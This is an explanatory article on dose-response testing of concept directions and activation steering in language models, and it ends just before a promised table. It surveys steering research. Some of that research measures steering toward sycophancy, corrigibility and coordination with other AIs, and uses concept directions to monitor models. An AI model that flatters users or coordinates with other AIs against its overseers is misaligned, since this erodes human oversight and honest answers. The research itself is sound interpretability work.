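# Dose-response tests of concept directions in language models

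## What is a dose-response test of a concept direction?

A concept direction is a vector that researchers propose as a language model's representation of a concept, such as fear, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) or a person's birth year. A dose-response test checks whether text with more of the concept produces internal activity further along the vector, and whether adding more of the vector while the model runs puts more of the concept into the output. Researchers want to use concept directions to monitor models and change their behavior, and both uses assume that a larger value along the vector means more of the concept.

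### Activations, directions and steering

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, and that list is the activation. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, these lists form a running sum called the residual stream: each layer takes the sum so far, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer the model converts the final activation into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

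$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i. With only two candidate tokens and equal logits, each token has a probability of 0.50. If one logit is 2 higher, its token has a probability of 0.88. Raising that logit by another 2 increases the probability only to 0.98, so equal changes in a logit do not produce equal changes in probability.

An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode high-level concepts as such directions. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) presents it as the assumption that makes steering a natural idea. A dose-response test is one way to check this hypothesis for a particular concept.

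The common way to find a direction is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, do this with pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question but end in different answer letters, A or B, only one of which matches the target behaviour. Because the prompts differ in a single token, the researchers hope that everything else cancels.

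Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation had only two numbers. Texts that express fear have a mean activation of (5, 6), and texts without fear have a mean of (2, 2). The difference of means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation is its dot product with this unit vector, and it measures how far the activation lies along the direction. The no-fear mean projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, and the fear mean projects to 7.8. A new text with activation (4, 3) projects to 4.8, two-fifths of the way from the no-fear mean to the fear mean. An activation of (8, 0) also projects to 4.8, because the projection measures only position along the direction, so two texts can have the same projection even if their activations are otherwise very different.

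Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model runs: h becomes h + αv, where h is the activation and α is the steering coefficient. With α = 0.5, the new text moves from (4, 3) to (5.5, 5) and its projection rises to 7.3. With α = 1, it moves to (7, 7) and its projection is 9.8, well past the average frightened text. With α = −1, it moves to (1, −1) and its projection is −0.2, below the average calm text. Each unit of α adds exactly 5 to the projection, whatever the starting point. Any vector would add a fixed amount per unit of α, so the projection at the steered layer is useless as the response in a steering test. The response has to be measured after the remaining layers and the softmax.

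Where a text ends up still depends on where it starts. The α that took the new text to 7.3 takes a text already at the fear mean from 7.8 to 10.3. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the method's major limitations that adding αv does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone may not determine the outcome.

### Two curves and four claims

The reading curve plots projection onto the direction against the intensity of the concept in the input. Someone testing a fear direction might write five versions of a story about a lost hiker, ranging from slight unease to terror, and plot the projection of each. The steering curve plots a measure of behaviour against the steering strength α. The experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and varies α. The measure might be the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

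*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sorts experiments on a direction into tests of correlation, manipulation, termination (remove the direction and look for a loss of performance) and recovery (remove it, put it back, and look for a return). A reading curve is a graded correlation test, and a steering curve is a graded manipulation test. Neither can replace the other. For example, Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how happy a scenario is, in Llama 2 13B Chat, a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The direction from logistic regression, a standard method for training a classifier, was the most accurate at distinguishing better scenarios from worse, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's text little or not at all. The difference of means did best across their tests as a whole.

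A researcher with either curve can make claims of four strengths, each of which includes the weaker ones. The weakest is that there is any effect, meaning that the response at some dose differs from the response at none. The second is that the effect has the right sign, meaning that a high dose gives more of the concept than a low one. The third is that the response is monotonic, meaning that no increase in dose lowers it. The strongest is that the response is linear, meaning that it rises by equal amounts for equal steps in dose. Some results from Panickssery and colleagues, on Llama 2 13B Chat without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer can give a chat model), show that a weaker claim can hold when a stronger one fails. The scores are the average probability of the matching answer over 50 test questions. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction or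 change.

| Behaviour | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

All four behaviours change in the expected direction between the outer columns. For sycophancy, though, adding the vector lowered the score from 0.63 in the middle column to 0.60. A drop of 0.03 over 50 questions could be noise, and the published table has no error bars. But Panickssery and colleagues also ran the test with system prompts that asked for the behaviour or for its opposite, and sycophancy was highest at α = 0 both times. This makes noise a less likely explanation, although the runs aren't independent because they used the same questions.

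The other three behaviours are monotonic over these three points, but none is linear. Corrigibility, for example, rises by 0.12 and then by 0.26, while refusal rises by 0.22 and then by 0.08. The scale may explain part of this, since a probability cannot exceed 1 and must flatten somewhere. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, prefer the difference between the two logits, which they expect to be closer to linear in the activations. They also note that the normalised probability always rises when the logit difference does. On a single input, switching between these scales therefore preserves monotonicity but may not preserve linearity. This is a reason to care more about the monotonic claim than the linear one, at least until somebody has argued for a particular scale.

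### What degrees add to an on/off comparison

Two points always lie on a straight line, so a comparison of "present" with "absent" cannot fail to look tidy. It is also easy to pass by luck. A direction that had nothing to do with fear would still put the two groups in the right order half the time. It would put five grades of fear in the right order once in 120 times, if every order were equally likely. (This count suits the reading curve, where each text is a separate sample. Neighbouring points on a steering curve come from the same prompt and nearly the same computation, so an orderly run of them is less of a feat.)

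Researchers build a difference-of-means direction to separate the two groups, so its success at separating new texts of the same sort is unsurprising. A bigger worry than luck is that it may separate them by something that only accompanies the concept. If the frightening stories all take place in forests and the calm ones in offices, the direction may mark forests. It may also mark a word such as "afraid". Zou and colleagues guarded against this second problem by excluding keywords that would give the emotion away from the more than 1,200 short scenarios they collected for six emotions. One scenario for fear is "Getting lost in an unfamiliar city without a working phone."

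The answer format can also separate the two groups of activations. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always split their activations by whether the answer letter was A or B. They could split them by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers, and for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model this split appeared suddenly between layers 9 and 10. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters across the two groups, but still suspect that some of their vectors represent a preference for certain letters or for "Yes" or "No" instead of the concept.

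None of these markers has degrees, since a story is either set in a forest or not, and an answer is either A or B. A forest direction would therefore give the stories about the uneasy hiker and the terrified hiker the same score, and its reading curve would be flat where a fear direction's should rise. Testing intermediate grades can reveal an error that testing only the two extremes would miss. It does not reveal every error, because some markers do increase with intensity. For example, a more frightening story tends to contain more frightening words.

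### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning is borrowed from medicine. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that dose-response is fundamental to judging causes in pharmacology and toxicology. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) applied it to settings where nobody controls the dose. His address, *The Environment and Disease*, gave nine viewpoints from which to study an association before calling it causation, and the fifth was the "biological gradient, or dose-response curve". His example was lung cancer among doctors. The yearly death rate per 1,000 was 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. He said this steady rise added "a very great deal" to the simpler finding that smokers die of the disease more often. If light smokers had died at a much higher rate than heavy ones, he said, the case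 would have been weaker but not necessarily destroyed, since some more complex relationship might explain it. He also cautioned that a satisfactory measure of the dose is often hard to get, and that none of the nine viewpoints is indispensable or can settle whether an association is causal.

In the same address, Hill argued that a critic who wanted to explain away the excess of lung cancer would need to find another feature of life linked both to smoking and to the amount smoked. Such features can exist. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* gives an example in which tuberculosis may rise step by step with alcohol consumption because overcrowding rises with both. Reading curves face the same problem because the texts differ in more ways than the one of interest. Steering curves avoid it because the experimenter sets the dose directly, much as a pharmacologist does, but they leave open what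 the vector itself contains.

Early work on steering made only occasional use of graded comparisons. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, from a single pair of prompts. It held the coefficient at 1 and compared sentences of varying relevance to weddings, finding that the vector improved the model's predictions more in the more relevant ones. Zou and colleagues mostly compared adding a vector with subtracting it or leaving the model alone. Their main exception was a test of bias in which they subtracted increasing multiples of a bias vector from Llama 2 13B Chat. When asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the unmodified model mentioned a woman 97% of the time. That share fell as the multiple increased, then settled at 50%.

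Panickssery and colleagues plotted behaviour against the coefficient for seven behaviours, both in multiple-choice answers and in free text that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They kept to a narrow range of coefficients after finding that large ones degraded the text. This is sensible for building a tool, but their curves stop before the region where they would be most likely to bend. The following year, Tan and colleagues used the same kind of plot and wrote that a good curve should be "monotonic and increasing with high slope".

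### Five shapes

A steering curve for fear might plot how frightened the model's story sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 10, against the steering coefficient, which ranges from 0 to 4. The numbers that follow are invented.

A rising curve increases at every step, as in 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. This example is also a straight line, so it supports all four claims.

A saturating curve climbs quickly and then levels off, as in 1, 5, 7, 8, 8, but it is still monotonic. The levelling may come from the scale rather than the model, because a reader who has already given an 8 has little room to score higher.

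A peaked curve rises and then falls, as when strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce scores of 1, 4, 7, 5 and 2. An experimenter who tested only strengths 0 and 2 would report a success, while one who tested only 0 and 4 would report almost no effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a similar rise and fall for the probabilities of most single tokens in a simplified model.

A flat curve stays at the same score as the dose changes, such as 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The vector may have no effect on fear, or the curve may be an average over many prompts, with scores rising for half of them and falling for the other half. The second explanation is plausible because Tan and colleagues found datasets in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Only curves for individual prompts can distinguish the two cases.

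A reversed curve falls as the coefficient increases, as in 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and it can do so in a perfectly straight line. The mundane explanation is that someone subtracted the means in the wrong order, which flipping the sign of v fixes. If the curve falls on some prompts and rises on others, neither sign of v will make it rise on all of them.

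## Does projection size track how strongly a concept is present in the input?

In most published tests, inputs with more of a concept tend to lie further along its direction. There is much less evidence that equal steps in the concept produce equal steps in projection, and some results that look graded could come from a direction that only separates "a lot" from "a little". The cleanest way to measure how projection changes with concept strength is to vary one number in an otherwise fixed prompt. Setting, length and vocabulary then stay the same, so they cannot explain a rise in the projection.

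### The Tylenol test

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this design on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each one. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 per emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back to the model and averaged the residual stream activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, where the emotion should have become apparent. The vector for an emotion e is the mean over its stories minus the mean over all the emotions:

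$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k$$

The "afraid" vector is a difference of means with emotional stories in general as the comparison group, so it keeps what distinguishes fear from other emotions.

The resulting vectors still responded at times to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of those activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They took enough of the top components to account for 50% of the variance and removed each emotion vector's share along them:

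$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_i (v_e \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Here each u_i is a unit vector along one component. Suppose the fear vector is (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and neutral texts vary mostly in the first number. The component is then (1, 0), the part to remove is (3, 0), and (0, 4) remains. The reasoning is that a direction along which neutral text varies a lot is unlikely to be about emotion. The qualitative findings also held without this step, using the raw vectors.

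In the dose-response test, the researchers varied X in the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" from safe to dangerous amounts. They recorded the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. By then the model has processed the whole message but written nothing, so its own wording cannot affect the measurement. They measured cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation and lies between −1 and 1. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that activation along "afraid" goes up and activation along "calm" goes down as the dose rises to life-threatening levels.

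*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) shows the original figure beside a repeat of the study on another model. According to Hong, the original figure has six templates, each with curves for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm". The only template Hong names besides Tylenol is about hours without food or drink, and "afraid" rises there too. The original cosines stay within roughly 0.08 of zero. These values are small, but an activation represents much more than one emotion, and the test depends on how the cosine changes with X, not on its absolute size.

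### The danger or the number?

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors follow the meaning of the prompt rather than "surface-level lexical or numerical patterns". Using a fixed template rules out most lexical explanations, but it does less to rule out numerical ones, because only the number changes. Projections onto a direction that only tracked the size of the number would also rise with milligrams of Tylenol and hours without food, since a larger number means a worse situation in both templates. The researchers show the curves in the main text without a correlation or a significance test, so readers have to judge by eye how orderly they are.

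The fall in "calm" adds only limited evidence. The emotion vectors differ mainly along an axis from pleasant to unpleasant, so when projections onto unpleasant emotions rise, projections onto pleasant ones tend to fall. A direction for large numbers that happened to overlap with the unpleasant end could produce both curves.

A template in which a larger number is better news would separate danger from numerical size. For example, it could vary how many months someone's savings will last after they lose their job. As the number grows, the projection onto a fear direction should fall, while the projection onto a number direction should still rise. Another option is to attach the same numbers to something harmless.

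In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) compared drug doses with a harmless control in three models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. They used vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as warmth and coldness, each a difference of means between two sets of model-written stories. In their Tylenol prompt, a cheerful user reports taking between 1,000 and 9,000 mg and asks for help getting more. They wrote a similar prompt about 100 to 900 ml of cough syrup and a plainer one about 100 to 19,200 mg of ibuprofen. In the control prompt, the user has walked between 1,000 and 9,000 steps, the same numbers as for Tylenol, and wants to do more. In all three models, projections onto the vectors they plotted rose with the drug dose and barely changed with the number of steps.

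The researchers chose the plotted vectors using a score that favors vectors that rise with drugs and not with steps, so a flat step curve is unsurprising. For each of the 1,036 vectors, they took the change in cosine from the lowest amount to the highest, averaged it over the three drugs and subtracted the change for steps. They then plotted the two top-scoring vectors in each model. The score ignored the concepts' names, so a vector unrelated to danger could have been chosen. They also plotted one random direction, which stayed near zero, but this compares the best two of 1,036 vectors with a single random draw.

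Despite these objections, at least one direction in each model depends on what the number counts, because a pure number direction would have responded to the steps. The selection also used only the lowest and highest amounts, so it did not guarantee that the projection would rise across the amounts in between. A stricter test would choose the vector before looking at any curves, and it could use the pair for calm and fear already in the set.

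### What the replications repeated

Hong came closest to repeating the original test, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same 171 emotions and the same number of stories. For each of the 24 combinations of template and emotion, Hong computed the Spearman correlation between X and the measured values. This correlation compares ranks, so it is 1 if the measured value rises with every increase in X and −1 if it falls with every increase. The correlation had the expected sign in 19 of the 24 cases, and its absolute value exceeded 0.7 in 20.

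If each sign were an independent coin flip, 19 or more would be correct about three times in 1,000. This figure overstates the evidence because the four emotions in a template share the same prompts and activations. Five combinations had the wrong sign, but only four had a correlation of 0.7 or smaller in size, so at least one with the wrong sign had a correlation stronger than 0.7.

Hong reports cosines from about −1.5 to 2, though a cosine can only range from −1 to 1. The report attributes the wide range to Llama's larger activations, but a cosine does not depend on activation length, so the values are probably plain projections. This should matter little for ranks within one template, since the prompts are nearly identical and their activations probably have similar lengths.

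Other replications omit the numerical test. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 vectors in Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without chat training, and studied how they lie relative to one another. Positions on the pleasant-unpleasant axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of emotions, against 0.81 for Claude. Positions on a second axis correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal (how agitated or energetic an emotion is), against 0.66 for Claude. Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated, because it held only with the full set of emotions and in late layers. *Gemotions*, a project on Google's Gemma4-31B, covers the layout of the vectors, their readings on two outside collections of text, and a steering experiment. Its vectors for "afraid" and "scared" point in almost the same direction, with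 a cosine of 0.974.

These results concern differences between emotions, not amounts of one emotion. The vector for "terrified" could lie further out on the arousal axis than the vector for "nervous" even if terrifying stories projected no further onto "afraid" than mildly worrying ones. Some of the layout is present before the model takes context into account. Hollowell found that the token embeddings, the fixed list of numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer, already had a correlation of 0.48 with ratings of pleasantness. The correlation with arousal was only 0.18 in the embeddings and rose to 0.67 about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

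Hollowell also found that, in ordinary text, at least 52% of the vectors peak on a token that carries no concept. A projection measured at its peak may therefore reflect something about the token rather than the concept. The Tylenol test avoids this problem by measuring the projection at the same colon in every prompt.

### Texts that people have graded

Number templates achieve their control by covering very little: one sentence and one quantity. A broader test uses varied texts that already have grades.

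Scherbakov and colleagues tested this with Amazon reviews of one, two, four and five stars. They took 100 reviews of similar length for each rating in each of ten product categories, and used the difference of means between the five-star and one-star reviews as a sentiment direction. The four groups fell in order of rating along this direction at every layer. Since the direction is computed from the one-star and five-star reviews, only the positions of the two-star and four-star reviews test whether projection tracks rating. With one star already below five, a random ordering of the four groups would be correct one time in 12.

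The response may be graded only because harsher reviews contain more harsh words. Scherbakov and colleagues count 37 layers, but Qwen3-8B, apparently the model they used, has 36. The extra one is presumably the token embeddings, which contain no information about context. If so, the average of a review's token embeddings, which doesn't depend on word order, is enough to rank the four groups.

In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) used much finer grades. Their 6,300 sentences come from Danish hymns, fairy tales by Hans Christian Andersen, prose by Ernest Hemingway and poetry by Sylvia Plath, and at least two people rated each sentence from 1 to 9. They built the direction from only 204 sentences with mean ratings of 7 or more and 168 with mean ratings of 3 or less, then tested it on all the others, including every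 sentence from the middle of the scale. The Spearman correlation between projection and rating was 0.66. It was 0.67 on EmoBank, a separate set of 8,870 sentences from sources such as letters, newspapers and travel guides.

This study used a sentence-embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers for comparing meanings and does not write text. The result supports using projection to grade sentiment, but it is only indirect evidence about the residual stream of a chat model.

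To judge whether 0.66 is high, Lyngbaek and colleagues compare it with the correlation between human raters, which was 0.63. This comparison favors the projection, because its score is a correlation with the raters' average, which is less noisy than any one rater. If two raters correlate at 0.63 and their errors are independent, a perfect measure of sentiment could reach about 0.88 against their average. Lyngbaek and colleagues also state that the projection meets or exceeds human agreement in every genre, but they report 0.69 for the projection and 0.73 for the raters on hymns, and 0.66 and 0.68 on fairy tales.

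Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, provide some graded evidence for chat models. *Neural Transparency* (2025) graded system prompts, which are the model's instructions, instead of a text. It used Haiku, another Anthropic model, to write five prompts at each of five levels of each trait, and fitted a straight line to the projections. The paper reports linear relationships, but a notably weak one for hallucination (making things up), which it attributes to the complexity of that behaviour. Each prompt's grade is the level Haiku was asked for, which may differ from the level it produced.

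### What a correlation can hide

Reading curves with very different shapes can have the same correlation. If stories with fear grades of 1 to 5 project to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is right. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.80. Agreement in rank is enough for the monotonic claim, but the linear claim needs equal steps in grade to produce equal steps in projection, which is called interval agreement.

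Interval agreement only makes sense if the steps on the input scale are equal. An extra 1,000 mg of Tylenol is always the same weight, but it is more alarming when added to a nearly dangerous dose than to a tiny one. Similarly, the step from 4 to 5 on a rating scale may not mean as much as the step from 8 to 9. A bend in a reading curve, like one in a steering curve, may therefore come from the input scale.

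Rating scales also have a maximum. A pleased customer and an ecstatic one both give five stars. If the projection separates them, its correlation with star ratings does not improve and may weaken, even though the direction is correctly distinguishing degrees of the concept. The projection can also level off, and a rank correlation is a poor way to detect this because the ranks stay in order as long as the values keep rising, however slowly.

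A more serious problem is that a high correlation can come from two clusters with no gradation inside either. Take six stories, three mild and three frightening, and two invented directions, A and B:

| Fear rating | Projection on A | Projection on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |

The correlation between the rating and direction A is 0.97 over all six stories but exactly 0 within each group of three. For direction B, it is 0.90 overall and −1 within each group. Both directions separate mild stories from frightening ones, but neither measures how frightening a story is.

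Spearman correlations are lower here, at 0.79 for A and 0.54 for B, but they do not solve the problem. If a direction completely separates two large groups of equal size but does not order the items within either group, the Spearman correlation is about 0.75. If the projection has only two values, the correlation is about 0.87. A projection that switched from one value to another halfway through the range of Tylenol doses would therefore exceed Hong's threshold of 0.7 for a strong correlation.

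Lyngbaek and colleagues found a real case with three clusters when they compared their projection with xlm-roberta, a classifier that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. To get a continuous score, they used the classifier's confidence, with a minus sign for negative sentences and 0 for neutral ones. The scores bunched at zero and at the two ends, with few in between. Even so, they correlated with the human ratings at 0.60 on the literary sentences and 0.65 on EmoBank, not far below the projection's 0.66 and 0.67. The difference between the two sets of scores was obvious only in the scatter plots and histograms.

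Clusters may also contribute to one of the emotion-vector results. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how it would feel about each of 64 activities, and found that activation along the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the model's preference for the activity in pairwise choices. But the activities came from eight categories, and Hong observes that in the plots for both Claude and Llama, the helpful activities cluster at high preference and the unsafe ones at low preference. Some of the correlation probably comes from these differences between categories. Computing it within each category would show how much remains.

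The same distinction applies to persona vectors. A correlation across prompts that request different levels of a trait may come entirely from the differences between those levels. In the *Neural Transparency* data, all five prompts at a given level have the same grade, so we can't check whether the projection also follows smaller differences. The literary sentences would allow this check, because Lyngbaek and colleagues built their direction without any sentence rated between 3 and 7. A correlation among only the sentences in that range could not come from the gap between the two extremes.

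## How are dose and response measured?

Unlike a drug dose in milligrams, the steering coefficient α has no fixed unit, so a coefficient of 2 can have a mild effect in one experiment and a destructive one in another. The measured response also depends on the scale chosen, and many papers reduce the dose-response curve to a single number. The choices of dose unit, response scale and summary number can each make the same model look more or less responsive.

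### Units of dose

Steering adds αv to the activation, so the push has length |α|‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector. Its likely effect depends on how long the activations are to begin with. The relative size of the push is

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r}$$

where r is the typical length, or norm, of an activation at the steered layer. The fear vector (3, 4) from the earlier example has length 5, so α = 2 gives a push of length 10. That is half the length of a typical activation at a layer where r is 20, but only a tenth at a layer where r is 100. A researcher who counts multiples of the raw vector would report this push as 2. One who first shrinks the vector to length 1 would report it as 10, and one who uses fractions of the typical norm would report 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the layer.

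Tan and colleagues use multiples of the raw vector. With a difference of means, α = 1 adds exactly the average gap between the two groups of texts, which they argue gives α the same meaning at every layer and for every concept. But the size of this gap can vary between vectors for the same behaviour in the same model. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares several refusal vectors by the lowest dose at which each flips the model between refusing and complying. For harmful requests to Tülu-3-8B, the median dose across prompts ranged from 0.82 to 2.46 times the raw vector, depending on the vector. The same doses varied little when measured in multiples of unit vectors. The raw coefficient mainly reflected the vectors' lengths, which ranged from 2.8 to 5.9, so using it would have made longer vectors look more efficient for a reason unrelated to their direction.

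The same α can also give different doses in different models, because the raw vector it multiplies varies in length relative to the activations. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, built directions for concepts such as Paris in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The length of the raw vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size. To push by a fifth of the activation norm, α would have to be 1.67 where the ratio is 0.12 and 0.74 where it is 0.27.

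The larger Qwen3 models appeared easier to steer with raw vectors at a fixed layer and coefficient. Wu and colleagues call this trend an artifact because it was no longer significant once they corrected the units, the response measure, or the choice of layer and strength. This does not rule out a trend. After the corrections, their best estimate was still a rise of 0.31 in the effect (a difference in log-probability) per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

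In their sycophancy study *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) scale every vector to length 1, which makes steering strengths comparable across vectors within one model. They use coefficients up to ±5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only ±500 on Qwen 3 32B. The tenfold difference reflects Qwen's shorter activations at the steered layer, although they set it by watching where the output broke down rather than by calculation. The same coefficient is therefore a different dose in each model. In one side test, they steered Qwen with a random vector at +2,000, a default left over from Gemma and ten times the strength of the test's main vectors. The model gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 factual claims.

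Sofroniew and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the average activation norm at the layer over a large dataset. They used a strength of 0.5 to test how emotion vectors change Claude's preferences between activities. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the norm of each token's own activation instead, so a token with an activation twice as long gets a push twice as long. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scales all vectors at a layer to a common length and reports both η and α, which lets readers convert between conventions. The size of the push relative to the activation also limits how far the push can turn it, which matters in one theory of the curve's shape.

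*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* claims that a relative strength means the same thing at every layer and in every model. Other evidence only partly supports this. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, using coefficients that scale with the activation norm. At a late layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, the norm was about 188, compared with 75 two layers earlier. The same coefficients therefore added a vector about 2.5 times as large at the later layer, and the output became incoherent. Equal fractions of the norm did not produce equal effects, though the larger vector and the layer's closeness to the output may both have contributed.

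*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) estimates the dose that moves refusal halfway between its lowest and highest levels, for six combinations of model and goal (more refusal or less). An automated AI research loop ran the experiments under the author's direction. In chat, this dose ranged from 4.8 on Llama-3.1-8B to about 2,320 on Gemma-3-12B, a 479-fold spread. Dividing by each model's activation norm cut the spread to 22-fold, or to less than threefold without Gemma. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in the models' sensitivity, so even a perfect unit of dose might not remove it.

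The dose also depends on which tokens receive the vector. Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token of the prompt, Kelkar and colleagues at every token, and Sofroniew and colleagues at the tokens that describe the activities they want to steer. Later layers combine information from many tokens, so adding αv at one token differs from adding it at all of them. Wu and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the layer, growing with depth and peaking in late layers. To reconstruct a dose, readers need the vector's length, the activation norm, the layer and the token positions as well as the coefficient.

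### Measures of response

The simplest responses come from questions with two fixed answers. Propensity is the model's leaning towards the target behaviour, and Tan and colleagues measure it as the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other:

$$m = z_{+} - z_{-}$$

Kelkar and colleagues subtract log-probabilities, which gives the same number because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Raj uses the probability of the matching answer when only the two answers count:

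$$p = \frac{e^{z_{+}}}{e^{z_{+}} + e^{z_{-}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The same change in m can change p by a lot or very little, depending on the starting point. Raising m from 0 to 1 takes p from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 23 percentage points, but raising m from 4.6 to 5.6 takes p only from 0.99 to 0.996, a gain of 0.6 points. For small changes, p changes by about p(1 − p) times the change in m, a factor of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A steering curve can therefore level off in probabilities while still rising in a straight line in logits. Logits are better for testing whether the model's computation has saturated, though probabilities are closer to what a user would notice.

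On a single question, m and p always move in the same direction, but over several questions the average curve can rise for one and fall for the other. Suppose steering raises m from 0 to 1 on one question and lowers it from 5 to 3 on another. The mean of m falls from 2.5 to 2.0, while the mean of p rises from 0.75 to 0.84.

A third measure is the share of questions on which the model favours the matching answer. It changes only when m crosses zero on some question, so it misses changes in m that leave the preferred answer the same. Kelkar and colleagues use vectors that represent roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, to reduce sycophancy, and report both this share and the mean logit difference. On Qwen, the judge vector lowered the mean logit difference by 1.70, nearly as much as the skeptic vector's 1.82. But it reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared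 with 18.1 for the skeptic vector. On Gemma, random vectors at +2,000 lowered the mean logit difference slightly, by 0.15, but raised the share by 3 percentage points.

All three measures depend only on the two answers. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.3, then p for A is 0.67. It is still 0.67 if strong steering has cut these probabilities to 0.0002 and 0.0001 and the model is about to produce incoherent text. Tan and colleagues checked their prompts and found that the two answer letters consistently had the highest logits. Kelkar and colleagues did not make such a check, which they list as a limitation.

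Free text shows what the model would write, but it needs a judge, usually another language model. If the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, the response is the share of outputs that show the trait. Pinto counts an output as a refusal only if it is also coherent, so that broken text doesn't count as a success. The standard error of a share p of n outputs is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 percentage points for a share of 50% and 200 outputs. Smaller steps in the curve are hard to distinguish from noise. Pinto also found that this measure correlates with output length, so if steering changes the length of answers, part of the curve may be due to length.

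A judge can also give grades. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), automated judges scored each answer separately for trait expression, coherence and relevance, at coefficients from 1 to 20. Grades can show that a story became somewhat more fearful, which a yes-or-no verdict may miss. But a judge's grades, like human ratings, may not be evenly spaced, which can distort the shape of the curve.

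Multiple-choice answers and free text do not always agree. In one example from Kelkar and colleagues, a user writes as the philosopher John Locke and asks Gemma to evaluate his views. When steered with the skeptic vector, Gemma writes that it must "respectfully disagree", but its choice between A and B does not change. Tan and colleagues rely on multiple choice, citing earlier findings that it generally correlates with free text. Raj found that steering effects transferred unevenly between the two formats.

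### Summaries of a curve

Tan and colleagues summarise a steering curve by its steerability, the slope of the straight line that best fits mean propensity against the coefficient:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i (\alpha_i - \bar\alpha)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sum_i (\alpha_i - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

The bars stand for averages. Their seven coefficients run from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, so the average coefficient is 0 and the squares add up to 7. The formula becomes

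$$s = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i m_i}{7}$$

The table shows it applied to three invented series of propensities. The last two columns give the rank correlation and the area under the curve, both explained below.

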